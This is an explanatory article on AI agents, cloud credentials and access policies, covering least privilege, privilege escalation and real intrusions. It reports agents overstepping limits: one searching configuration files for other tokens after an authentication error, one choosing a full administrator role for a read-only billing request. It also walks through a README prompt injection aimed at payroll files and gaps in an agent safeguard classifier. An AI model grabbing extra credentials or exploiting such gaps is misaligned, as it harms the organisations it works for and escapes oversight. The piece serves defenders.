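# AI agents, secret stores and access policies: why credential exposure is ranked as the highest risk

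## What secrets, identities and access policies are

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud provider's interface. Almost all the company files, databases, source code and servers it could use are controlled by systems that accept requests only from identities they recognise, and each identity may do only certain things. So an agent that reads a sales report or restarts a server does it under some identity, which the agent or the software running it must first prove.

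A credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate, proves an identity. A secret is a credential or other value that gives access to anyone who knows it. An identity may be a person's user account, a service account made for a program, or a role that people and programs take on temporarily. An access policy defines which actions an identity may take on which resources. Cloud engineers usually call it an IAM (identity and access management) policy.

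Authentication means verifying who is making a request, and authorisation means granting that party access to something. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined the two terms in roughly this way in 1975, when the concern was several people sharing one computer. The distinction matters for agents because a request can pass authentication and still be one that nobody wanted.

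### The path of one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why last night's sales report was empty. The file is in S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Other clouds use different names for much the same steps.

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The model only produces text, in this case a command that would fetch the file.
2. The software around the model checks the command against its own rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these rules let the call run, block it or hold it until a person approves, as Anthropic describes.
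3. The AWS command-line program finds a credential on the machine and signs the request with it. The signature tells AWS who is asking and guards the signed parts of the request against tampering on the way. The secret key itself stays on the machine.
4. AWS matches the credential to an identity and assembles what it calls the request context. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, this holds the action, the resource, the identity and its policies, details of the resource, and surrounding facts such as the network address and the time.
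5. AWS compares that context with every policy that applies and allows or denies the request.
6. The storage service returns the file or an error, and CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, can record the event.

The request context does not include the developer's question, the conversation or the agent's reasons for requesting the file. If the agent used the developer's role, the log entry shows that role. AWS runs some tool servers for agents that mark each request they pass on, and a policy or an auditor can check for that mark. Without such a mark, a policy cannot distinguish an agent's action from a person's.

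### How a policy decides

An AWS policy is a short structured document. The core of one for the sales files might look like this:

```json
"Statement": [
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales/*"},
  {"Effect": "Deny", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales/payroll/*"}
]
```

`s3:GetObject` is the action of reading a stored file, and the asterisk means "anything under this path". The first statement lets the identity read everything in the sales folder, and the second excludes the payroll subfolder.

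The basic rule has three parts. AWS denies every request by default; an explicit allow overrides that default; an explicit deny overrides any allow. In the simple case, then, AWS permits a request if at least one Allow statement matches it and no Deny statement does. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the two kinds of refusal separate names. A Deny statement produces an explicit deny, while an implicit deny is what happens when no statement covers the request at all. Either way, the request fails. The difference matters once somebody edits the policy, for instance by adding a broad statement that allows every S3 action:

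| Request | Under the policy above | After the broad Allow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read a June sales file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a payroll file | Denied explicitly | Still denied |
| Delete a June sales file | Denied implicitly | Allowed |

An implicit deny lasts only until someone grants the permission, perhaps for an unrelated reason. An explicit deny overrides such a careless grant unless someone deletes the Deny statement.

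Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for denying access by default, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They reasoned that when a system lists who is allowed in, a mistake tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let someone in, and nobody notices.

Real accounts are more complicated than the example because a resource can have its own policy. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, permissions from the identity's policy and the resource's policy are added together when both are in the same account, so an identity may be able to do more than its own policy shows. Companies can also add policies that limit what the others grant. The root user, the original owner of the account, has full access, and an ordinary IAM policy cannot explicitly deny it anything, so almost no policy would restrict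 an agent running with root credentials.

### Static, short-lived, bearer and bound credentials

A static key works until somebody cancels it, whereas a short-lived credential expires by itself. AWS customers can set a temporary credential to last from a few minutes to several hours. Defenders who find a stray AWS key can tell which kind it is from its identifier, which begins with AKIA for long-term keys and ASIA for temporary ones. A temporary key also comes with a security token that indicates when the credentials expire.

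AWS strongly recommends temporary credentials, because developers don't have to embed a permanent key in an application or remember to revoke a credential that has already expired. But until it expires, a temporary credential gives the same access as a static key with the same permissions. Its holder can also request a new one as long as the underlying permission remains, so expiry hinders an attacker who only copied a credential much more than one who still has access to the machine that receives new ones.

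*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition of a bearer token: any party that possesses it can use it. (OAuth is the common standard by which a person lets one program use another service for them.) A thief can therefore use a copied token. AWS keys are not quite bearer tokens, because the secret part signs the request and is not sent with it, but anyone who copies the key can sign requests too.

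The alternative is a token that works only for one holder. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specified one such scheme:

- The client program generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one, and uses it to sign its request for a token.
- The server that issues the token ties it to the public key.
- Every later request carries a fresh proof, signed with the private key. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
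- The receiving server refuses the request if the proof is missing or does not match.

A bound token copied out of a log file is therefore useless without the private key. But Fett and colleagues concede that malicious code running inside the client can use the signing key without stealing anything, and they leave that threat out of scope. They were thinking of hostile scripts in web pages. A misled agent that can operate the client program seems able to do much the same, so binding helps against stolen tokens but does very little to stop an agent from misusing a token within the client.

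### Where credentials sit

A good place to keep secrets is a secret store, a service that holds them, controls who may read them and logs each read. AWS sells one called Secrets Manager. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, a guide that sorts companies into five levels of maturity, puts agents with shared keys and static tokens at the lowest level. By the second level, companies use Secrets Manager to rotate credentials, regularly replacing old ones with new ones. At the third, a central vault manages the agents' tokens.

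A program must prove its identity before a secret store will release anything to it, so at least one credential has to come from outside the store.

Developers often keep secrets on their laptops in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts, or in configuration files in the home directory. Coding agents have added another file, commonly named `mcp.json` after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The developer uses this file to specify which tool servers to start and which AWS credentials those servers should use. The agent program also needs its own keys. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code stores these in the Keychain, the Mac's password store, when it can, and relies on file permissions on Windows and Linux.

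Build systems, which test and publish code automatically, also often hold credentials, because they have to download private packages and push finished software to servers. Agents now run on these systems too, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises anyone who puts Claude Code in a container, including on existing build machines, to review which credentials and tokens are reachable from inside.

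Every virtual server on AWS has an instance metadata service, at an address that only software on that server can reach. AWS describes this service as a way to avoid writing keys into servers by hand. The operator attaches a role to the server, and the service supplies temporary credentials for that role to the programs running there. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The AWS command-line program collects and uses them automatically.

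Assigning a role to a server is safer than pasting a key into a file, but an agent with a command line on that server can usually use all of the role's permissions, even though nobody gave the agent a key. AWS also warns that software on the server that makes web requests for other people, such as a proxy, can expose the role's credentials to them.

### Whose permissions the agent has

On a developer's own machine, an agent usually acts under the developer's identity. Coding agents take their AWS credentials from the local environment, and AWS finds that developers often point them at a personal administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. The company wrote those permissions for a person. For example, it may let an administrator delete any stored file because it trusts that administrator to know which files matter. An agent using the same role can also delete any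 file, but it lacks that knowledge.

The agent can also use the credentials in more than one way. Requests sent through one of AWS's own MCP servers carry a mark, so a policy can identify them and, for example, refuse deletions. But if the agent runs the equivalent command in a shell, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no mark. That refusal then does not apply, and the agent can do whatever the underlying role permits.

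The agent can easily read files on the laptop too. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that confines the shell commands the agent runs, but according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026, those commands can by default read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Newer releases can block named credential files and remove sensitive environment variables before each sandboxed command, but only if somebody configures them to, as the developer blog Arrange Act Assert points out.

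Agents that run on company servers can work differently. The operator chooses a role for the agent in advance, and the AWS guide calls for one that no human shares. Some of these agents act for a particular user, and others start on a schedule or in response to an alarm. The guide warns against letting an agent that acts for a user take on that user's role, because the agent then has all the user's permissions for the whole session, and the logs no longer show which of the two did what. It recommends that the agent instead keep its own identity and pass along a signed statement identifying the user.

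### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In Anthropic's example, a README, the introductory file of a code project, contains unusual instructions that Claude Code might incorporate into its actions.

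In the empty sales report example, the project's README could contain an instruction for agents to fetch the payroll files as well. If the agent complied, its request would have a genuine signature and the developer's identity, and AWS would evaluate the policies correctly. The sample policy would block the request because it explicitly denies access to payroll, but a typical administrator role would allow it.

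An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. AWS lists simple errors, such as an agent that is supposed to clean up temporary files but mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. AWS advises assuming that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever its intended task.

The classic response is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The principle comes from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege. They gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example of the same principle.

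It is harder to tell which permissions are necessary for an agent than for an ordinary program. An engineer can read an ordinary program's source code, list every call it makes and grant exactly those permissions. An agent chooses its calls as it runs, so no such list exists beforehand. AWS therefore suggests setting permissions by asking how much harm would be acceptable if the agent stepped outside its task. That seems right, but it requires a judgement, whereas the older method relied on something closer to an inventory. When an agent stops with an access-denied error, teams tend to add the missing permission without asking whether the agent should have needed it. An agent that began with read-only access can end up with delete rights across several services without anyone having decided that it should have them.

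## Why reading a secret is ranked above other reads

Reading a secret is ranked above other reads because it lets the reader act, as well as giving them information. An agent that reads a database password can then open the database, and so can anyone who later obtains the agent's transcript. A scheme that sorts operations only into reads and writes would treat this the same as reading a sales report, which gives the agent only sales figures, because neither operation changes anything.

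The argument for ranking secret reads above other reads rests on four properties of secrets, some more important than others. Sensitivity alone would not justify the distinction, since a payroll file is sensitive too.

### What sets a secret apart

A secret can be used outside the environment where the agent found it. A coding agent's sandbox and permission rules restrict only that agent, so someone who copies a key from its transcript can use it on another computer without those controls. The cloud provider may still log the requests, but it logs them under the key's identity, so they can look like that identity's normal work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that a person using a stolen agent credential can carry out sensitive operations and bypass the agent's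 behavioural guardrails. The agencies mainly blame organisations that keep keys static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. This argument is strongest for static keys and bearer tokens, and much weaker for bound tokens.

A secret also tends to give access to more than the task needs, because it was issued for another task or for a whole team. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic objected that those tokens could have been meant for a different task. Permissions also tend to grow over time, as Microsoft warns, so an old key may give access to more than it did when it was stored.

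One secret can lead to others, because configuration folders, source code and build systems often hold credentials. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer support system, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the agents are poorly separated. Attackers commonly use stored credentials to make this kind of move.

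Finally, nobody can undo a disclosure. The owner can revoke the key so that the copy stops working, but this doesn't reverse whatever its holder has already read or changed. Microsoft adds that revocation is slow and incomplete when several agents share a secret. Irreversibility is nevertheless a weaker reason than it seems for ranking secrets above other confidential data, because nobody can undo the leak of a customer list either, and a customer's home address can't be revoked. A company that had to lose one or the other might well prefer to lose the key, provided it noticed in time. Unlike other confidential data, a secret also lets its holder take actions until the owner revokes it.

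### A small model of reach

Let C be the set of credentials an agent holds, and A(C) the set of resources those credentials open. Some of those resources contain further credentials. Write F(A(C)) for the credentials that somebody with access to A(C) could find there. The reach then comes from a simple procedure:

1. Start with C₀, the credentials the agent has at the beginning.
2. Add whatever those credentials lead to: Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ F(A(Cₙ)).
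3. Repeat until a round adds nothing. The resources open at that point are the reach.

The procedure always ends, because a company has a finite number of credentials and every round except the last adds at least one.

An ordinary read leaves C and A unchanged, while a secret read enlarges C. A policy change that grants access enlarges A, so the same credentials open more than before.

An agent's reach already includes the secrets it could read but hasn't, so reading one expands what the agent can do with its next command but not its reach. For an outsider with no credentials, a leaked key expands reach from nothing to everything that key leads to.

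In a hypothetical example, a company with ten resources and five credentials asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report was empty.

| Credential | Location | Resources it opens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Report key | Held by the agent from the start | Sales reports, application logs, deployment settings |
| Build token | Deployment settings | Source code, build system |
| Production key | Build system | Customer database, database backups, email service |
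| Test payment key | Build system | Payment test site |
| Payroll key | Nowhere in the other nine resources | Payroll files |

The report key opens three resources. One of them, the deployment settings, contains the build token, which opens two more, for a total of five. The build system contains the production key and the test payment key, which together open four more, for a total of nine. Those four hold no further credentials, so the procedure stops there. The agent needed two resources, the reports and the logs, but it can reach nine, which is everything except the payroll files.

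The keys differ a lot in how many resources they let the agent open. The test payment key adds one. The build token adds two directly, but six once the agent uses all the access it leads to. If the agent reads a thousand sales reports, the number of resources it can open stays at three. If an administrator edits the report key's policy to cover payroll too, that number rises to ten, even though the agent has learned no new secrets.

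The model also indicates where a defender gets the most for the least effort:

| Change | Reach afterwards |
| :- | -: |
| None | 9 |
| Take the production key out of the build system | 6 |
| Take the build token out of the deployment settings | 3 |
| Deny the report key access to the deployment settings | 2 |

If an agent can reach a customer database only with a token stored in a folder it can read, moving the token elsewhere cuts off that access without changing the database's own permissions. A check that stops the agent from reading the token would do the same. This seems to me the best practical reason for singling out secret reads, because a company can protect everything a secret unlocks by putting a control on one file or one store entry.

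The model is crude. It counts the customer database and the payment test site as one resource each, and it leaves out expiry dates, network restrictions and bound tokens, which would all reduce the true reach. It also leaves out ways of gaining power without reading any secret. For example, an agent that can edit code in the build system may be able to get that code run under another identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes the "confused deputy", a highly privileged agent that a less privileged user manipulates into doing what the user couldn't do directly. In its example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent can change contracts and approve payments by sending the agent carefully worded requests.

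Two keys held together can give access to something that neither reaches alone. For example, one key might download an encrypted backup while the other reads its decryption password. The simple model leaves out such cases because it only adds up what each key reaches separately. Microsoft makes a similar point about roles, warning that several "reasonable" ones can combine to allow a high-impact chain of actions, and recommends analysing an agent's permissions in aggregate. A company that reviews each role on its own could approve them all without seeing the problem.

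### What published schemes restrict

No single standard defines which agent actions need the strictest control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call the relevant standards immature. They want a human to approve high-impact actions, but CyberScoop reported that they let system designers decide which actions those are.

In its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of design guidance, AWS sorts agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Under *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk and reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval. AWS doesn't mention secrets or permission changes when it describes the tiers.

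AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the same collection, sets a baseline for human approval by type of operation. Read-only operations need no approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval. Taken literally, this baseline would let an agent fetch a production password from a secret store without asking anyone, because fetching is a read. AWS also tells companies to consider which resource an action touches, so a company can move secret reads into a stricter class if it thinks to do so.

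In its July 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends additional approval for "high-impact actions like delete, export, or privilege changes". These examples do not include reading a secret, although sending one out of the company would presumably count as an export. Microsoft treats secrets mainly as a matter of identity design, recommending that each agent have its own identity and that agents not share secrets.

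The most detailed list comes from Anthropic. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. The original design had more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or exfiltrating data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Anthropic classed scanning credential stores for usable tokens as crossing a trust boundary, and changing the agent's own permission settings as weakening security.

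By late November 2026 the default list was longer and more specific about credentials. Anthropic now names these among the blocked actions:

- granting IAM or repository permissions
- writing to a secret manager
- printing a live credential into the transcript or a file
- requesting credentials from a cloud server's instance metadata service
- reading credentials that belong to the host machine and not to the task

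Oddly, the list includes writing to a secret manager but not fetching a value from one. A command that fetched a live key and printed it would still seem to fall under the printing rule.

A user can clear what Anthropic calls a soft block by asking for exactly the blocked action, but nothing the user says clears a hard block. As of October 2026, Anthropic's only built-in hard block was on data exfiltration, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of sending code or secrets to an external destination. Granting an IAM permission is therefore a soft block. A user can clear it by naming the role and the identity, but a vague request to sort out an access problem shouldn't be enough.

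OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the feature should block: sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and destroying things when there is a significant risk of irreversible damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the underlying criterion as serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and lists exposing secrets alongside deleting data.

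| Scheme | What decides the restriction | Secrets named? | Permission changes named? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AWS, three tiers | Impact and reversibility | No | No |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | High impact | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, auto mode | A list of rules, most of which the user can override | Yes: several ways of obtaining, printing or sending them | Yes |
| OpenAI, Auto-review | Serious or hard-to-reverse harm | Yes: probing for them and sending them out | Only as weakening security |

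Other organisations' lists vary in the same way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, calls for human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of critical steps include deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. Stanford University tells its staff to require approval for permission changes, deletions, spending, deployments and several other things. It covers secrets separately, with advice to use short-lived tokens and approved secret managers.

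Several of these lists include permission changes, but none puts merely reading a secret in a top tier of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, though they mostly restrict hunting for credentials, exposing them or sending them elsewhere. The stricter rule, which requires the same approval for reading a production secret as for deleting a database, follows from the argument about reach but is not yet common in the published schemes.

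Much of the difference in how secret reads are ranked depends on what people mean by "reversible". Reading a secret doesn't change the system, so someone who compares the system before and after will classify the read as harmless, while someone who considers what the reader can do next will rank it much higher. AWS's term "impact" is broad enough to include those later actions, but only if the people assigning actions to tiers count what a secret makes possible.

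### Is the class too broad?

Many secrets give access to almost nothing, like the test payment key in the invented example, which is for a site where no real money moves. Anthropic made an exception for such cases from the beginning. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced some of the March 2026 default rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and they allowed hardcoded test API keys and placeholder credentials in examples.

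Many operations that involve no secret are also worse than exposing a test key. When Anthropic reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Examples on the scale were overwriting a scratch file (0), deleting rows from a production database (7) and leaking a company's entire source code (10). Exposing the test payment key would presumably score close to 0, far below the deletion. The build token is harder to grade because it gives access to the source code, so exposing it could lead to a 10, or to no harm if nobody ever uses it. A rule that ranked every secret read above every deletion would therefore be wrong.

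Anthropic's original auto mode design let coding agents read files and search text without consulting the classifier, because both were on a fixed list of safe operations. If a developer had left a production key in a plain text file, an agent could read it without that check.

That is still largely true. As of late November 2026, according to Anthropic, file reads in auto mode skip the classifier, and the default rules explicitly allow an agent to read a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep a project's keys, and send those credentials to the service they belong to. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026 version) lists reads as running without a prompt even in Manual mode, the setting meant for people who want to review every action. Codex has a similar gap because Auto-review applies only when an action needs approval to cross the sandbox boundary, and Codex can normally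 read files without crossing it.

Anthropic has added a permission prompt and a setting to Claude Code. The prompt appears the first time the agent uses its file tools on something outside the project folders. The user can refuse and block all such reads from then on, or accept and never see the prompt again. The prompt doesn't appear in background sessions or non-interactive runs, or when the agent reads a key stored inside the project.

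Anthropic's rules treat exposing a key inconsistently. The classifier should stop a command meant to print a live key into the transcript, yet the agent can open the file containing that key and read it into its working context without review. Anthropic mostly controls the next step, when the agent tries to use the key or send it somewhere. That choice is reasonable, because a developer's agent often needs the project's keys to run the program, and a question at every read would be tiresome. But control over use covers only the agent's own actions. Once the key is in a saved transcript, someone else can use it without going through the classifier.

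The best reply to the complaint about breadth is that people rarely know what a secret can reach when the agent asks for it. A key is just a string of characters, and its name may be out of date. Working out its reach means finding every policy that applies to its identity, including those attached to individual resources, and then every stray credential in whatever it opens. Few teams have done that for all their keys. In the example, the build token and the test payment key might both be labelled `API_KEY`, even though the build token leads to six resources, including the customer database, and the payment key leads only to a test site.

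The agent's own judgement is not a good substitute for this ranking. Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource as one cause of dangerous actions by agents. In a later incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked the agent to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The classifier stopped it. The agent misjudged how much access the role gave, and it could make the same mistake with a stored key.

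Checking unlabelled keys can be worth the cost even when few of them are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unlabelled key in fifty opens production systems, one in a thousand reads of such a key ends in misuse, and each misuse costs $500,000. The average loss per unlabelled read is then $500,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 1,000, or $10. If a check takes an engineer two minutes and costs $3, it pays for itself as long as it prevents at least three misuses in ten. All of the expected loss comes from the one key in fifty that opens production systems, so while nobody can tell which keys those are, it makes sense to rank all unlabelled keys by the risk of the most dangerous ones.

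If a company has confirmed that a key opens only the test site, an approval check before an agent reads it costs $3 and prevents almost nothing. The check may even do harm, since people who face too many pointless approval requests stop reading them. The company could keep confirmed test keys in a separate part of its secret store, let agents read those freely, and require approval for the rest. It would have to confirm the keys again whenever somebody changed the policies behind them, because a test key becomes a production key as soon as its identity gains production access.

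## How a change to an access policy can become full control

An agent that can change access policies can use that permission to obtain more permissions. For example, if it can edit the policy on its own identity, it can give itself access to the payroll files and the customer database, and the right to delete both. In the reach model, this expands what its existing credentials open, and the agent doesn't need to read any secrets to do it. Other write access, such as permission to overwrite the sales files, lets an agent ruin data but not gain further access.

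An explicit deny offers little protection here, because an identity that can edit the policy containing the deny can delete it. A reviewer should therefore assume that such an identity already holds every permission it could grant itself, which may mean full control of the account.

### Permissions equivalent to administrator access

Cloud providers don't label the permissions that let someone take over an account. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells software for mapping such permissions, calls some of them "administrator access wearing a disguise". The main kinds are these:

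| Permission | What it looks like | What its holder can obtain |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Edit policies or attach them to identities | Routine administration | Any permission, including for itself |
| Create keys or reset passwords for other identities | Help-desk work | Everything those identities may do |
| Change who may assume a role | Upkeep of a role the holder can't use | That role's permissions, once the holder adds itself |
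| Start a workload under a stronger role, or change the code of one already running under it | Ordinary deployment | That role's permissions, through the workload |

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed the more than 14,000 operations AWS supports, looking for any that pass permissions from one identity to another. They condensed what they found into 219 templates. Each template names two types of identity, such as a group and a user, and lists the operations that can pass permissions from one to the other.

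Only 15 of the templates cover direct requests, such as attaching a policy to oneself. Another 149 cover what Hu and Khurshid call delegation, in which the holder gets another service to make the change. For example, an identity that can update a deployment template may be able to get the deployment service to give a program a stronger role. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each route, but a company that watches only for direct policy edits misses most of the known routes.

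### Why one permission at a time tells a reviewer little

Consider the right to replace the code of a Lambda function, which is a small program that AWS runs on demand. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a public catalogue of ways to escalate privileges in AWS, explains that the value of this right depends on what else is in the account:

- If the company has no functions, the right is useless.
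- If its functions run without roles, the holder can run code but gains no new AWS permissions.
- If the functions have only weak roles, the holder gains some permissions but can't directly become an administrator.
- If one function runs under an administrator role, the holder can take over the account, provided that something runs the function afterwards.

The policy granting the right could have the same wording in all four cases. A reviewer could correctly approve it in March, and in June a colleague could give one function a stronger role for an unrelated reason. The same right would then amount to administrator access, though nobody had edited the policy.

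The effect of rules about who may assume a role can change in the same way. SpecterOps points out that a rule trusting a whole AWS account can in practice trust every identity in it, including those created after the rule was written.

Developers also grant these permissions to programs that don't need them. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared the source code of 789 open-source Lambda applications with the permissions their developers had granted. It found permissions usable for privilege escalation in 93 applications, but only 19 needed them. In 699 of the 789, a single policy covered every function, so a permission meant for one function went to all of them.

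The figure of 19 may be too low, because the method infers from the code which permissions are needed. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran five of the applications on AWS with only the permissions their method had kept, 21 of 31 functions worked as before. Even so, the gap between 93 and 19 is wide enough to suggest that many of these grants are accidental.

### Finding the paths with a graph

Since the danger lies in combinations, software that looks for it has to consider the whole account at once. Hu and Khurshid's method is a good example because it handles changes to permissions as well as the permissions that exist today. It resembles the reach procedure, except that it follows permissions from identity to identity:

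1. Draw every user, group, role and workload as a point, and record the permissions that each has directly.
2. Draw an arrow from y to x wherever x could receive y's permissions. Mark the arrow open if x receives them now, and closed if that would take a change.
3. Copy permissions along the open arrows. If P(x) is the set of permissions that x holds, then each open arrow from y to x replaces P(x) with P(x) ∪ P(y). Repeat until nothing changes.
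4. Check whether the identity under suspicion now holds a permission that can open a closed arrow. If so, open it and return to step 3.
5. Report an escalation path if that identity ends up with the permission it should never have, such as reading customer data.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a server whose role couldn't read the customer files but could assume a second role that could. In the graph, the arrow from the second role to the server starts closed. The server's own permission opens it, and the right to read the files then flows to the server. A reviewer could easily approve both roles, because one has no access to customer data and the other has a plausible reason for it.

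Hu and Khurshid tested their detector against three publicly available tools. On 500 artificial configurations, those tools missed between 12% and 26% of the escalations, and the new detector missed none. That result is less impressive because they had a language model generate the configurations from some of the same documentation they had used to write their templates. A more telling test used two real company configurations, in which the escalation paths had five or more steps. The three existing tools missed both, but the new detector found both, taking less than 40 seconds on the larger one. However, two configurations are a very small sample, and both came from the same cloud security startup.

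A scanner can't find an escalation path that relies on a method its makers don't know about. A researcher listed 21 escalation methods for AWS in 2018, and by December 2025 Datadog Security Labs had catalogued 65. Of those 65, 27 could not be detected by any of the open-source tools Datadog evaluated. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an agent's identity can't escalate its privileges, although a path the scanner does find is usually worth fixing.

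### UNC6426: from a developer's token to a new administrator role

In August 2025, attackers hid malicious code in Nx, a popular toolkit for JavaScript developers. When an employee of one company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, an update ran the code. It stole the employee's token for GitHub, where the company kept its source code. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), the malware also tried to use an AI tool already on the employee's computer to search for configuration files.

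A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the stolen token to explore the company's GitHub environment, where it obtained a service account's credentials. The token gave no direct access to AWS, but the company had set up its AWS account to trust its GitHub build system and issue it temporary credentials for a deployment role. The attackers could use the service account to request those temporary credentials.

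The deployment role was meant to set up infrastructure from templates, but it could also create roles and attach policies to them, with no limit on how powerful those policies were. The attackers deployed a template whose only purpose was to create a role with full administrator rights. They went from a stolen token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours.

The attackers used the new role to read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypt application keys. They also renamed all the company's internal code repositories and made them public. The company detected the activity three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the attackers' access.

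Google Cloud's main recommendation is to remove standing permission to create roles or attach policies, and to grant that permission only for a limited time or after a second approval. It concludes that without standing permission, the attack would have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely". It adds that an alert for when a build account creates an administrator role would have detected this step immediately.

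The company's build system used temporary AWS credentials, but these did not prevent the attack because the attackers controlled an account that could request new ones. The deployment role's excessive permissions mattered more than how long each credential lasted.

An analysis of only the company's AWS account could have shown that the deployment role was equivalent to an administrator, but not that an ordinary developer's GitHub token could be used to reach that role. To find that connection, the graph would have to include GitHub and the trust between the two systems.

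### The Sysdig case: administrator access in eight minutes

The second intrusion was much faster, and the attacker started without permission to change policies. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the attack, which their employer, the security company Sysdig, observed on 28 November 2025, in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The victim had left AWS keys in publicly readable storage. The keys belonged to a user that could read settings and data across much of the account and change the code of Lambda functions.

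The intruder first tried to assume several roles whose names suggested administrator rights, but AWS denied the requests. However, an existing function ran under an administrator role, so the intruder replaced its code with code that would create new keys for an administrator's user account. The first attempt targeted a user who had no administrator rights, despite the user's name, but a later attempt succeeded. Getting from stolen keys to administrator access took eight minutes.

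The intruder then used 19 identities, which made the activity harder to trace and access harder to cut off. These included four existing users for whom the intruder had created new keys, and a new user with administrator rights. The intruder copied secrets, logs, source code and internal files, and ran AI models at the victim's expense. The intruder also started an AI training server that cost $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes.

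Brucato and Clark blame the function's overly permissive role for the escalation. They recommend giving functions only the permissions they need, and limiting the right to change code to specific functions and to identities that deploy code. Either measure would have closed this route. AWS instead said, in a statement included in HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, that its services "operated as designed" and that the compromise came through misconfigured storage. Misconfigured storage explains how the intruder got in, but not how a user without administrator rights became an administrator, which depended on the role the company chose for one function.

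Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder used a language model, partly from the style of the code and how quickly it was written. The intruder also tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim's organisation, including one made up of the digits in ascending order. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. If they are right, finding a usable combination of permissions, which once took a skilled person some time, is now so fast that defenders have only a few minutes to respond.

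The case also shows a weakness in ranking operations by name. A scheme could place every policy change in its top tier and still classify a code update as an ordinary deployment. Here the code update gave the intruder administrator access before anyone had changed a policy. To rank the update correctly, the company would have had to consider which role the code would run under.

### The billing request

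An agent can grant full control of an account even when no attacker is involved. In the billing incident inside Anthropic, Claude started with a legitimate request for read-only access and would have granted an administrator role at the root of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier stopped the action before it did any damage, and Claude then either found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user.

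Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose that role. One plausible reason is that a role with full access certainly covers billing, whereas a narrow role might lack a needed permission and cause an error. Narrow options exist, such as AWS's ready-made policy for read-only access to its billing console.

Language models have made similar mistakes before. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models wrote AWS access policies from plain-language descriptions. The policies tended to be too permissive, largely because the descriptions were imprecise. Current models are much more capable, but "read-only billing access" is a fairly precise request, so better wording alone probably won't prevent the error.

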